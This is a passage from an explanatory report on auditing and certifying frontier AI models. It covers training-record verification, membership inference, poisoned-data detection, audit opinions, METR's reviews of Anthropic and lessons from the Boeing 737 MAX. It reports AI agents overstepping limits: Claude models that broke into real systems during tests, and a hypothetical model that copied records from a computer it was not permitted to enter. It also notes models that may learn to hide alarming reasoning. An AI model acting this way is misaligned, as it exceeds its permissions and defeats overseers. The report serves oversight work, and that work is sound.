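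Their attacks spread the false data evenly through the run, which makes it easier to detect. If a developer hid one poisoned document in each of 250 updates, repeating a random 1 per cent of updates would catch at least one about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If the developer put all 250 documents into a single update, the chance of catching them would be 1 per cent, though one update may not be enough to change the model's behaviour lastingly.

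The fast version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machines and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge, copy or alter this program. That may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, the use they have in mind, but a certifier should hesitate to assume the same of a frontier developer, which has excellent engineers and complete control of the machines.

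### Guessing from the model's behaviour

Someone without access to the record can still try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method scores how well the model predicts the text. But a model can predict a formulaic legal notice well without having seen that particular notice, so better methods compare the model's score with that of a similar model that hasn't seen the text.

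Membership inference has become harder as models have grown. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), developers now train larger models on more data and repeat it fewer times, so each document leaves a weaker trace. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference works markedly better on fine-tuning data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually careful test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit that publishes its models, their training data and the order in which the data was used. The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include in training. They then repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion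 tokens, with the chosen documents replacing 0.135 per cent of the tokens. AI2's original run was a nearly perfect comparison because it used the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

For documents that the model saw once, the inserted one gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs. The effect was clear on average but rarely identified a particular document. With false accusations limited to 1 per cent, the main method caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. Methods without a comparison model caught at most 1.6 per cent, and random guessing would catch 1 per cent. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of the documents flagged by the main method would be false alarms.

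Documents that the model had seen repeatedly were much easier to detect. The same method caught about 79 per cent of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Groups of documents were also much easier to detect than single ones. With 13 matched pairs, a test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group. This test requires unseen documents of the same kind and a comparison model trained in almost the same way, which an outsider would rarely have. With only AI2's published checkpoint from before the stage, the test would need 87 pairs.

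The study also shows how a publisher acting in good faith could conclude that a developer had used its papers when the developer had used somebody else's. The model got better at predicting scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra improvement from inserting a particular paper.

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data by scoring the model's response to it. A high score gives a novelist good reason to ask for the training record, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained on the book. Proof would require knowing how often a model that hadn't seen the book would produce such a score, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model without the book to find out. They often use texts published after the training data ends as a substitute, but newer texts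 also differ in subject and style. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple software with no access to the model separated the old texts from the new ones better than the reported membership inference methods did.

### Detecting test questions in the training data

An auditor can prepare for this problem before publishing a test. Suppose the auditor of Model A generates 1,000 random 20-digit numbers, picks one at random to print beside the network descriptions, and keeps the other 999 secret. If a later version of the model assigns the printed number a higher probability than any of the others, the chance of that happening by luck is only 1 in 1,000. Because the auditor chose the number at random, this calculation doesn't require comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the test. The auditor does need access to the model's log-probabilities.

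The order of the questions can serve the same purpose. If the author shuffled them before publication, a model that was not trained on the test should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than other random orders.

A positive result from either method is strong evidence that the test leaked, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it didn't. The model may have seen the test too few times to memorise it, or the developer could have removed the number or rewritten the questions.

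The auditor can also search the data record for the questions. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of AI2's training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched the documents they planned to insert, and removed 156 documents as a result. They acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased matches may remain. An auditor could run a similar search on a closed developer's premises, but it would cover only the data the developer had recorded.

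### Why a matching text is weak evidence of influence

When training data is open, people can also search it for text from a model's answer. AI2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. A reader can then check whether a surprising claim repeats a website, or whether a fluent paragraph is a copy.

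A match between a model's answer and a training document shows that the text was available during training, but not that the model gave the answer because of that document. If Model A types a command to guess a password, and the same command appears in the hospital technician's forum post, the command may also appear in many manuals, and the model might have used it even if the developer had left the post out. A document can also influence an answer without matching it, because the model can learn an idea from the document and express it in other words.

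Testing whether data influenced a model requires training the model with and without that data and comparing the results. A transcript can make this practical by showing where to look. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, so that the developer needs to share only the data used between them. If Model A began accessing computers it was forbidden to use between checkpoints 612 and 613, the auditor could search that segment's data for hacking walkthroughs and ask the developer to repeat the segment without them. If the behaviour still appeared, the walkthroughs in that segment were probably not the main cause.

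Apollo Research also wants outsiders to review the decisions that developers make during a training run. For example, a developer that notices alarming statements in a model's reasoning may train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. If the developer does this often enough, the model may learn to hide the problem. Because each document in the record could be harmless, an auditor with a complete record would still miss this unless the developer had also written down why it added each dataset.

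### Secure hardware and mathematical proof

The auditor would not have to repeat any computation if the hardware could prove what it had run. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they ran on which data, a process called attestation. If every stage of training came with such a statement, the auditor could follow the hashes in the statements from the starting parameters to the model on sale. Any undeclared training would change the parameters, and the hashes would no longer match, so a complete set of matching statements would also support a developer's claim that it did not use particular data.

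*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes secure hardware as fast, but using it requires trusting the company that made the chip and the design of the enclave. The auditor must also consider whether the developer could tamper with chips in its own building.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker, and they keep the data hidden. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to its dataset and parameters, then proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data. In principle, the developer of Model A could prove that its dataset doesn't include the solutions page without showing the auditor any of the data.

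The cost rules this out for a frontier training run. Xia and colleagues collected published figures, which are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and settings:

| What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a model, without training | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 2 to 4 minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
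| A model's answers, according to a vendor's blog post without peer review | 31 billion parameters | 1 second for 53 tokens |

If the thousandfold overhead applied to a whole training run, proving three months of training would take 250 years on the same hardware. The overhead would probably be higher for full training, since LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters. Memory is also a limit, because proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The proof fits on one processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

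*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the easier task of proving how a finished model scores on the auditor's texts. The developer commits to the parameters before the auditor reveals the texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds for 512 tokens, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. A certifier could use this to confirm a score without holding the parameters. The proof contains no evidence of how the developer trained the model, so it would not settle any of the three claims about Model A.

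### What an auditor could attest today

Here, a model is fully open if its developer publishes the training data, their order, the code and the checkpoints. Publishing only the parameters is not enough. The table assumes that the auditor of a closed model has the training record and a transcript, and can work on the developer's premises.

| Statement | Closed model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|
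| "This document is in the record that the developer lodged." | Yes | Yes, and anyone can check |
| "This passage does not appear word for word in the record." | Yes | Yes, and anyone can check |
| "The segments that the auditor repeated match the saved checkpoints within the stated limit." | Yes, where the developer kept the necessary settings and provides the hardware | Yes, and anyone with suitable hardware can check |
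| "Removing these documents from this segment changes the model's behaviour." | Only if the developer agrees to run the experiment | Yes, at the investigator's expense |
| "The developer trained on nothing outside the record." | No | Only if somebody repeats the whole run, and even then small additions could hide within the limit |
| "Nothing in the training data was derived from this document." | No | No, unless every model that wrote synthetic data is equally open |

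The main advantage of an open model is that sceptics can repeat the search or the training themselves instead of trusting the auditor. For a closed model, the auditor should publish the chance that its check would miss falsified segments. If the auditor of Model A repeated 50 of the 1,000 segments and found no discrepancy, it should report that, if ten segments had been falsified, a check of this size would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

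## Reporting findings and getting them acted on

The auditor of Model A, the hypothetical frontier model, now has one blocking finding, several lesser ones and a list of questions it couldn't settle. The audit report has to show the certifier and the developer's customers how far they can rely on the model, and show the developer which specific problems to fix.

### The parts of an audit report

ISED asks evaluators to state at least what a test was for, how they ran it, which version and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest. An audit report needs all of this, plus an opinion and a record of the evidence the auditor couldn't get.

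| Part | What it covers | Possible entry for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Versions and risks examined, and what the auditor left out | Version 2.1 and two internal models, for hacking only |
| Criteria | The claims or rules the auditor judged against | The developer's claims about hacking, and its own release rules |
| Evidence | What the auditor saw, and what it asked for and didn't get | Logs from four rounds of testing; the developer refused those from a fifth |
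| Method | Tests, harness, budget and raters | Forty simulated networks, with defences graded beforehand |
| Findings | Each problem with its grade, and the developer's reply | Blocking: the agent copied records from a computer it had no permission to enter |
| Assurance level | How much confidence the conclusion deserves | AAL-2 |
| Dissent | Disagreements within the audit team, with reasons | One rater graded the blocking finding a step lower |
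| Validity conditions | What has to stay true for the conclusion to hold | The tools, filters and standing instructions listed in the annex |
| Interests | Who paid, and any past work for the developer | Fixed fee from an independent fund, no past work |

Financial audit reports rarely disclose disagreements within the audit team. AI auditors should disclose theirs, because their methods are much less settled. In November 2026, for example, METR acknowledged some internal disagreement about how fast Anthropic was progressing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

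The conditions that an audit opinion depends on can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An audit opinion that assumed filters for every user would have been invalid for that entire period.

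### Four forms of opinion

Financial auditors express their conclusion in one of four standard forms. The choice depends on whether they found something wrong or simply couldn't get enough evidence, and on whether the problem is confined to one area or undermines the whole. The same forms would work for an AI developer's claims:

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for Model A |
|---|---|---|
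| Clean | The evidence is sufficient and supports the claim | "The evidence supports the developer's claim that version 2.1 cannot break into a well-defended network without human help." |
| Qualified | There is an error or a gap in the evidence, but it is confined to one area | "Except for one internal model, which it never tested for hacking, the developer followed its own release rules." |
| Adverse | The claim is wrong as a whole | "The developer's claim that version 2.1 stays within its permitted computers is false." |
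| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that the auditor can't form an opinion | "The auditor gives no opinion on whether the developer has a model that is better at hacking, because the developer refused access to its list of models." |

Certifiers should treat a disclaimer of opinion as a serious warning, as it is in finance, even if the developer presents it as neutral. Otherwise a developer that expected an adverse opinion could get a milder result by withholding evidence.

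Auditors also need to know how large an error must be to change their opinion. For company accounts, they often start from about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. AI auditing has no equivalent threshold, but a certifier could set a rule that any blocking finding prevents a clean opinion on the claim it concerns.

The auditor should give a separate opinion on the developer's own safety checks. An American listed company can receive a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its internal controls in the same year, if the auditor does enough extra work to confirm figures that the company's own checks couldn't guarantee. Something similar happened when METR reviewed Anthropic's work in May 2026.

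### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, and METR reviews them. These reviews are the closest existing practice to an audit opinion. METR's *Updates* page lists five of them between October 2025 and November 2026.

The May review covered a section of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model of its own, automating research in any field. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several weaknesses in this evidence:

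- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the survey couldn't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 49 per cent one.
- Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify, which could have put pressure on them, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
- One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed it met the threshold.
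- Anthropic considered only full automation. A model that did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR concluded that Anthropic's section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. In financial auditing terms, METR gave a clean opinion on the claim and an adverse opinion on Anthropic's case for it. Quoting only METR's agreement could make the review sound like an endorsement of both.

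METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. It then published two versions, one reviewing the report as it stood and one taking into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped two objections, including the one about the miscounted employee, but kept those about the survey's design and the reasoning. So METR mainly expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, though the larger problem was the survey itself. METR recommended that readers use the original version. This is a good rule for audits too, because a company shouldn't be able to erase a finding by fixing the problem just before publication.

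Anthropic could have vetoed the May review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. It had the same powers over the October review of the misalignment section in its August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the review's conclusions.

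For the November review, METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reaches that point. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This resembles a qualified opinion in an audit, and the qualification matters because crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger action.

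METR could also compare the public report with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", but wrote in the private version that the true figure was plausibly higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who read only the public report couldn't have known how close the estimate was to 2.

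The companion assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

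### Do companies act on outside findings?

The best industry-wide evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

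The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

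The study found a documented response to 14 per cent of the problems, which is a minimum for how often companies acted. A developer that fixed a jailbreak quietly, or announced a new filter without crediting the people who exposed the need for it, would count as not responding. But a hospital that buys the model can't tell whether a problem was fixed quietly or not at all, so the study fairly measures what customers can rely on. It also covers a period when few findings had any legal force, since Europe's enforcement powers began only in the last month of that period.

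The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They suggest formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes.

### What gives a finding force

The simplest of these procedures is to set deadlines. The certifier could require Model A's developer to stop unattended security jobs within a day, explain the cause within ten days and submit a repaired version within sixty. The auditor would then test the repair on new simulated clinics, because the developer could have trained the model to behave well in the old ones. If the developer disputed the finding, it would have to publish its reasons by the same deadline.

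The auditor's report should go directly to the board, since managers may have reasons to soften it. Directors can be sued for failing to oversee safety, and a written audit finding makes it harder for them to argue that they didn't know about a danger. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to pursue such a claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. But shareholders bring these cases on behalf of the company, so the cases do little for outsiders harmed by a model.

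Regulators can impose a deadline on an unwilling developer. The European Commission can already order a company to reduce a risk. Large customers can do something similar by contract. A hospital group could require Model A's developer to report any qualified, adverse or disclaimed opinion within five days, and reserve the right to stop paying while a blocking finding remained open. A small clinic lacks that bargaining power, so governments and large buyers have a reason to agree on standard terms that others can copy.

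Insurers can charge developers more for leaving faults unrepaired. Suppose an unrepaired fault in Model A raises the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss from 1 to 3 per cent. The expected loss rises from $20 million to $60 million, so an insurer covering the full loss should charge at least $40 million more. The developer would save money by making a $15 million repair. But if the policy pays no more than $500 million, the expected payout rises by only $10 million, and the repair costs more than it saves in premiums. Victims would bear much of the remaining risk unless the developer were legally required to compensate them and could afford to.

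Liability can fill that gap, and an audit report may help victims prove that the developer knew about a fault. But a developer may then prefer not to have findings in writing. It might ask for an oral briefing, or have its lawyers hire the auditor and then claim that the report is legally confidential. A certifier can prevent this by requiring the auditor to send the full written report to the certifier and the developer at the same time.

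### False comfort and minimum compliance

Critics of auditing worry that it reassures the public without changing what companies do. The Belfer figures support them, and so does the fact that people can repeat a verdict such as "low risk" without its qualifications. The prospect of an outside review can change a company's conduct before the review is written, which partly answers the critics. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. This is only one example, and Anthropic is its source, but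 it suggests that having to hand over evidence can be useful in itself. To limit false reassurance, the certifier could keep a public list of findings, with the deadline for each repair and whether anyone has verified it.

A legal duty may lead companies to do only the minimum required. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that five leading developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says it was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework sets no binding rules for the models it uses internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Calvin's list of complaints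 and covers a long response from Dario Amodei.

The legal minimum should be judged against what companies do voluntarily. If companies publicly answer only about one serious finding in seven, a law requiring them to answer every one would be a large improvement, even if many of the answers were grudging. The minimum also matters most for the least careful developer, which is unlikely to do anything voluntarily. Where a law lets companies write their own criteria, as in Illinois, legislators could also require them to respond to findings outside their own frameworks.

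### What to publish and when

Some findings are dangerous to publish. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. One possible timetable comes from software security, where Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of making it, without explaining how the flaw works.

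The auditor of Model A could follow the same pattern. It would tell the developer and the certifier about the blocking finding immediately, and soon afterwards name the affected version publicly and publish the grade and advice to customers. It could publish the full method once the developer had repaired the fault, or after 90 days. No software repair makes a recipe for a biological weapon safe to release, so if the finding includes one, the public version should give only the type of danger and the grade, and a government body with the right expertise should receive the rest.

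Secrecy also prevents rival developers from looking for the same weakness, and customers may go on using a faulty product. The auditor may also fail to keep the secret. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026, one involving the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Commercial secrets need a different test, because their release would hurt the company more than the public. For the redacted METR assessment, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

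### Protecting people who test in good faith

Many useful findings come from people who, unlike appointed auditors, have no contract with the developer. Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who demonstrates a jailbreak may lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI lets its outside evaluators publish without approval after a model's release, if they ran the tests independently on the released version. This is a company policy, so OpenAI can change it.

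In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime statute. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who shows that a model gives racist advice, which isn't a security flaw in the ordinary sense. A safe harbour law could bar developers from suing researchers or closing their accounts if the researchers report problems promptly, avoid other people's data and withhold dangerous details for an agreed time. Criminals would also claim to be researchers, so an independent body should decide disputed cases.

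The safe harbour should protect against claims by the developer, but not against claims by outsiders harmed by a test. All four break-ins that Anthropic describes happened during tests built by the same outside evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

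## Issuing, supervising and withdrawing the certificate

The audit report on Model A, the hypothetical frontier model, goes to a certifier, which decides whether to issue a certificate and, later, whether to withdraw it. American officials have made such decisions about aircraft since the 1920s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on which Amodei based his June proposal, supervises an aircraft from early design through years of service. The agency's best-known failure, its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, is unusually well documented.

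### How an aircraft gets and keeps its certificate

An aircraft manufacturer and the authority first agree on the certification basis, the list of safety rules that the design has to meet. They then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, such as by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. If the evidence is good enough, the authority issues a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer needs a separate production approval to build the aircraft, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate.

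The authority must also approve later changes to the design. If a danger appears in service, the authority can ground the whole fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or operate it differently. Accident investigators work separately. In the United States they belong to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and can criticise it.

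| Aviation step | Counterpart for a frontier model | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification basis | A list of risks, with a limit for each | No common list; Illinois lets each developer write its own framework |
| Means of compliance | Agreed tests, harnesses and budgets | Voluntary guidance |
| Tests | The auditor's tests and its examination of the company | Some, with uneven access |
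| Type certificate | A certificate for one version with its tools and safeguards | Nothing |
| Production approval and airworthiness certificates | A check that each product runs the certified version with its safeguards on | Hashes can identify the parameters, but nobody routinely checks the rest |
| Approval of changes | Review of new training, tools or filters before release | The developer decides |
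| Airworthiness directive | A binding order to repair, restrict or switch off | The European Commission has similar powers; the Illinois and California laws contain none |
| Independent accident investigation | Investigators who can demand logs and interview staff | Apparently nothing; developers choose whom to invite |

The production step matters even though a computer can copy parameters perfectly, because a customer may receive them without the safeguards. This happened when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months.

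### Software that the FAA did not understand

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to reassess only what it changes and what the change affects, and can keep some parts of the old design under older safety rules. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

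Boeing had a financial reason to make the MCAS software sound minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a June 2013 meeting at which employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". Those who agreed to the plan included a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf.

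Some Boeing employees check parts of a design for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. Most aviation authorities delegate work in a similar way because it gives them access to far more engineers than they could hire. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

By then Boeing had evidence that the software could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the authorised employees knew about the test. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of these employees told the FAA about the test.

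In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Hours later, at Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign but key certification engineers did not. Even the Boeing chief engineer who approved it told the House committee he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

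The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out which switches would stop it. The captain reported several warnings after landing but didn't mention the switches. The next day the same plane took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people aboard died.

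Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for this kind of failure. The aircraft kept flying while FAA certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail for the first time and Boeing worked to finish a software fix by 12 April 2019. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

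The production check had failed too. The certified design included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and kept delivering them. One of its authorised employees agreed to a plan to delay the repair until 2020.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its tone is harsh, but less political investigations support its central findings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This may be the most worrying finding for anyone designing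 an AI certificate, because better compliance with the same process would not have been enough.

### The 2020 reform and delegation today

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, with software that compares both sensors. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate on critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

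The certification of the smaller MAX-7 reflects these changes. The FAA approved the aircraft in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and how pilots would respond (FAA, 2026). It also required a better system for alerting the crew.

The FAA is meanwhile again letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft. It had stopped Boeing from doing so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks, so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. According to the FAA's July 2026 announcement, eight months of data showed comparable production quality whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates, so Boeing has issued all of them since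 20 July.

The alternating weeks were a sensible trial, and an AI certifier could run a similar one before letting anyone else sign on its behalf. But everyone knew whose week it was, and the trial only checked whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. It couldn't show whether a Boeing employee would now tell the FAA about an alarming simulator test.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. Years after the reform, a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cited continued reports of such pressure from the inspector general, an expert panel and whistleblowers. The inspector general's 2021 recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule was still open in June 2026.

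### Lessons for assessors inside a developer

The embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work for outside organisations, so they are more independent than Boeing's authorised employees were. A closer parallel to Boeing would be a certifier that let a developer's own safety staff approve Model A. AI certifiers should not do this while their methods are so new.

At Boeing, people inside the company had evidence that the certifier never received, and independence alone would not have solved that problem. Each embedded assessor should therefore have a written duty to report serious concerns directly to the certifier, without needing the developer's permission. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing results on models used only internally. A certifier could accept a similar limit on publication, as long as it did not restrict the information the certifier itself receives.

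The certifier also needs staff who understand what they are told. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that too few FAA specialists may have worked on the 737 MAX, and that some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key technical aspects. A certifier that relied entirely on METR or Apollo Research could have the same problem. The certifier should make decisions about new kinds of risk itself and delegate routine ones, such as whether the developer ran a familiar test correctly.

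Finally, the developer shouldn't decide what counts as new. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing had presented it as a modification. The developer of Model A would have a similar reason to describe a powerful new tool as an update to an old one.

### How far the comparison holds

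Aircraft engineers know how often parts fail and can check their calculations against decades of flight records, whereas a new AI model has no service record. For airliners, the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

Aircraft designs also change slowly. Boeing applied to certify the first 737 MAX in 2012 and received the certificate in 2017, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete. Models also face attackers, so a safeguard that works one month can fail the next because someone has found a new way around it. Harm from a model may also be harder to notice than an airliner crash, since someone who uses a model to commit fraud is unlikely to report it.

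Because of these differences, an AI certificate deserves less confidence than a type certificate. The certification steps can still transfer, because most of what went wrong with the 737 MAX had little to do with physics. Boeing changed the software without updating its safety assessments, engineers relied on an untested belief about how people would react, and the certifier didn't know which version it was approving. An AI certifier can guard against each of these failures by listing its assumptions, reviewing changes before release and keeping the power to stop a product.

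Some of the procedures need to be stricter for AI. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the Changed Product Rule worked well for separate changes but poorly for their combined effect. An AI model might receive thirty small updates in a year, none of which seems worth a review. The certifier could require a full examination after every ten minor changes or every six months, whichever comes first. Europe's Code of Practice has a similar weakness in its exception for models at least as safe as an earlier one. After a long chain of such comparisons, the newest model could be relying on tests of a very different earlier model.

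A developer that hosts its own model can remove a dangerous tool for every customer within hours, whereas an airline may need weeks to repair a fleet. Suspending one feature also costs much less than grounding every aircraft, so a certifier has less reason to wait for proof before acting.

### Who should issue the certificate

The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that current proposals range from licensed private assessors to a government body that approves systems before release. A third possibility is an industry-run body.

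| Issuer | Expertise | Speed | Risk of capture | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Hard to recruit on government pay | Often slow, but can act without the developer's consent | Political pressure, or too close a relationship with a large developer | None within a country |
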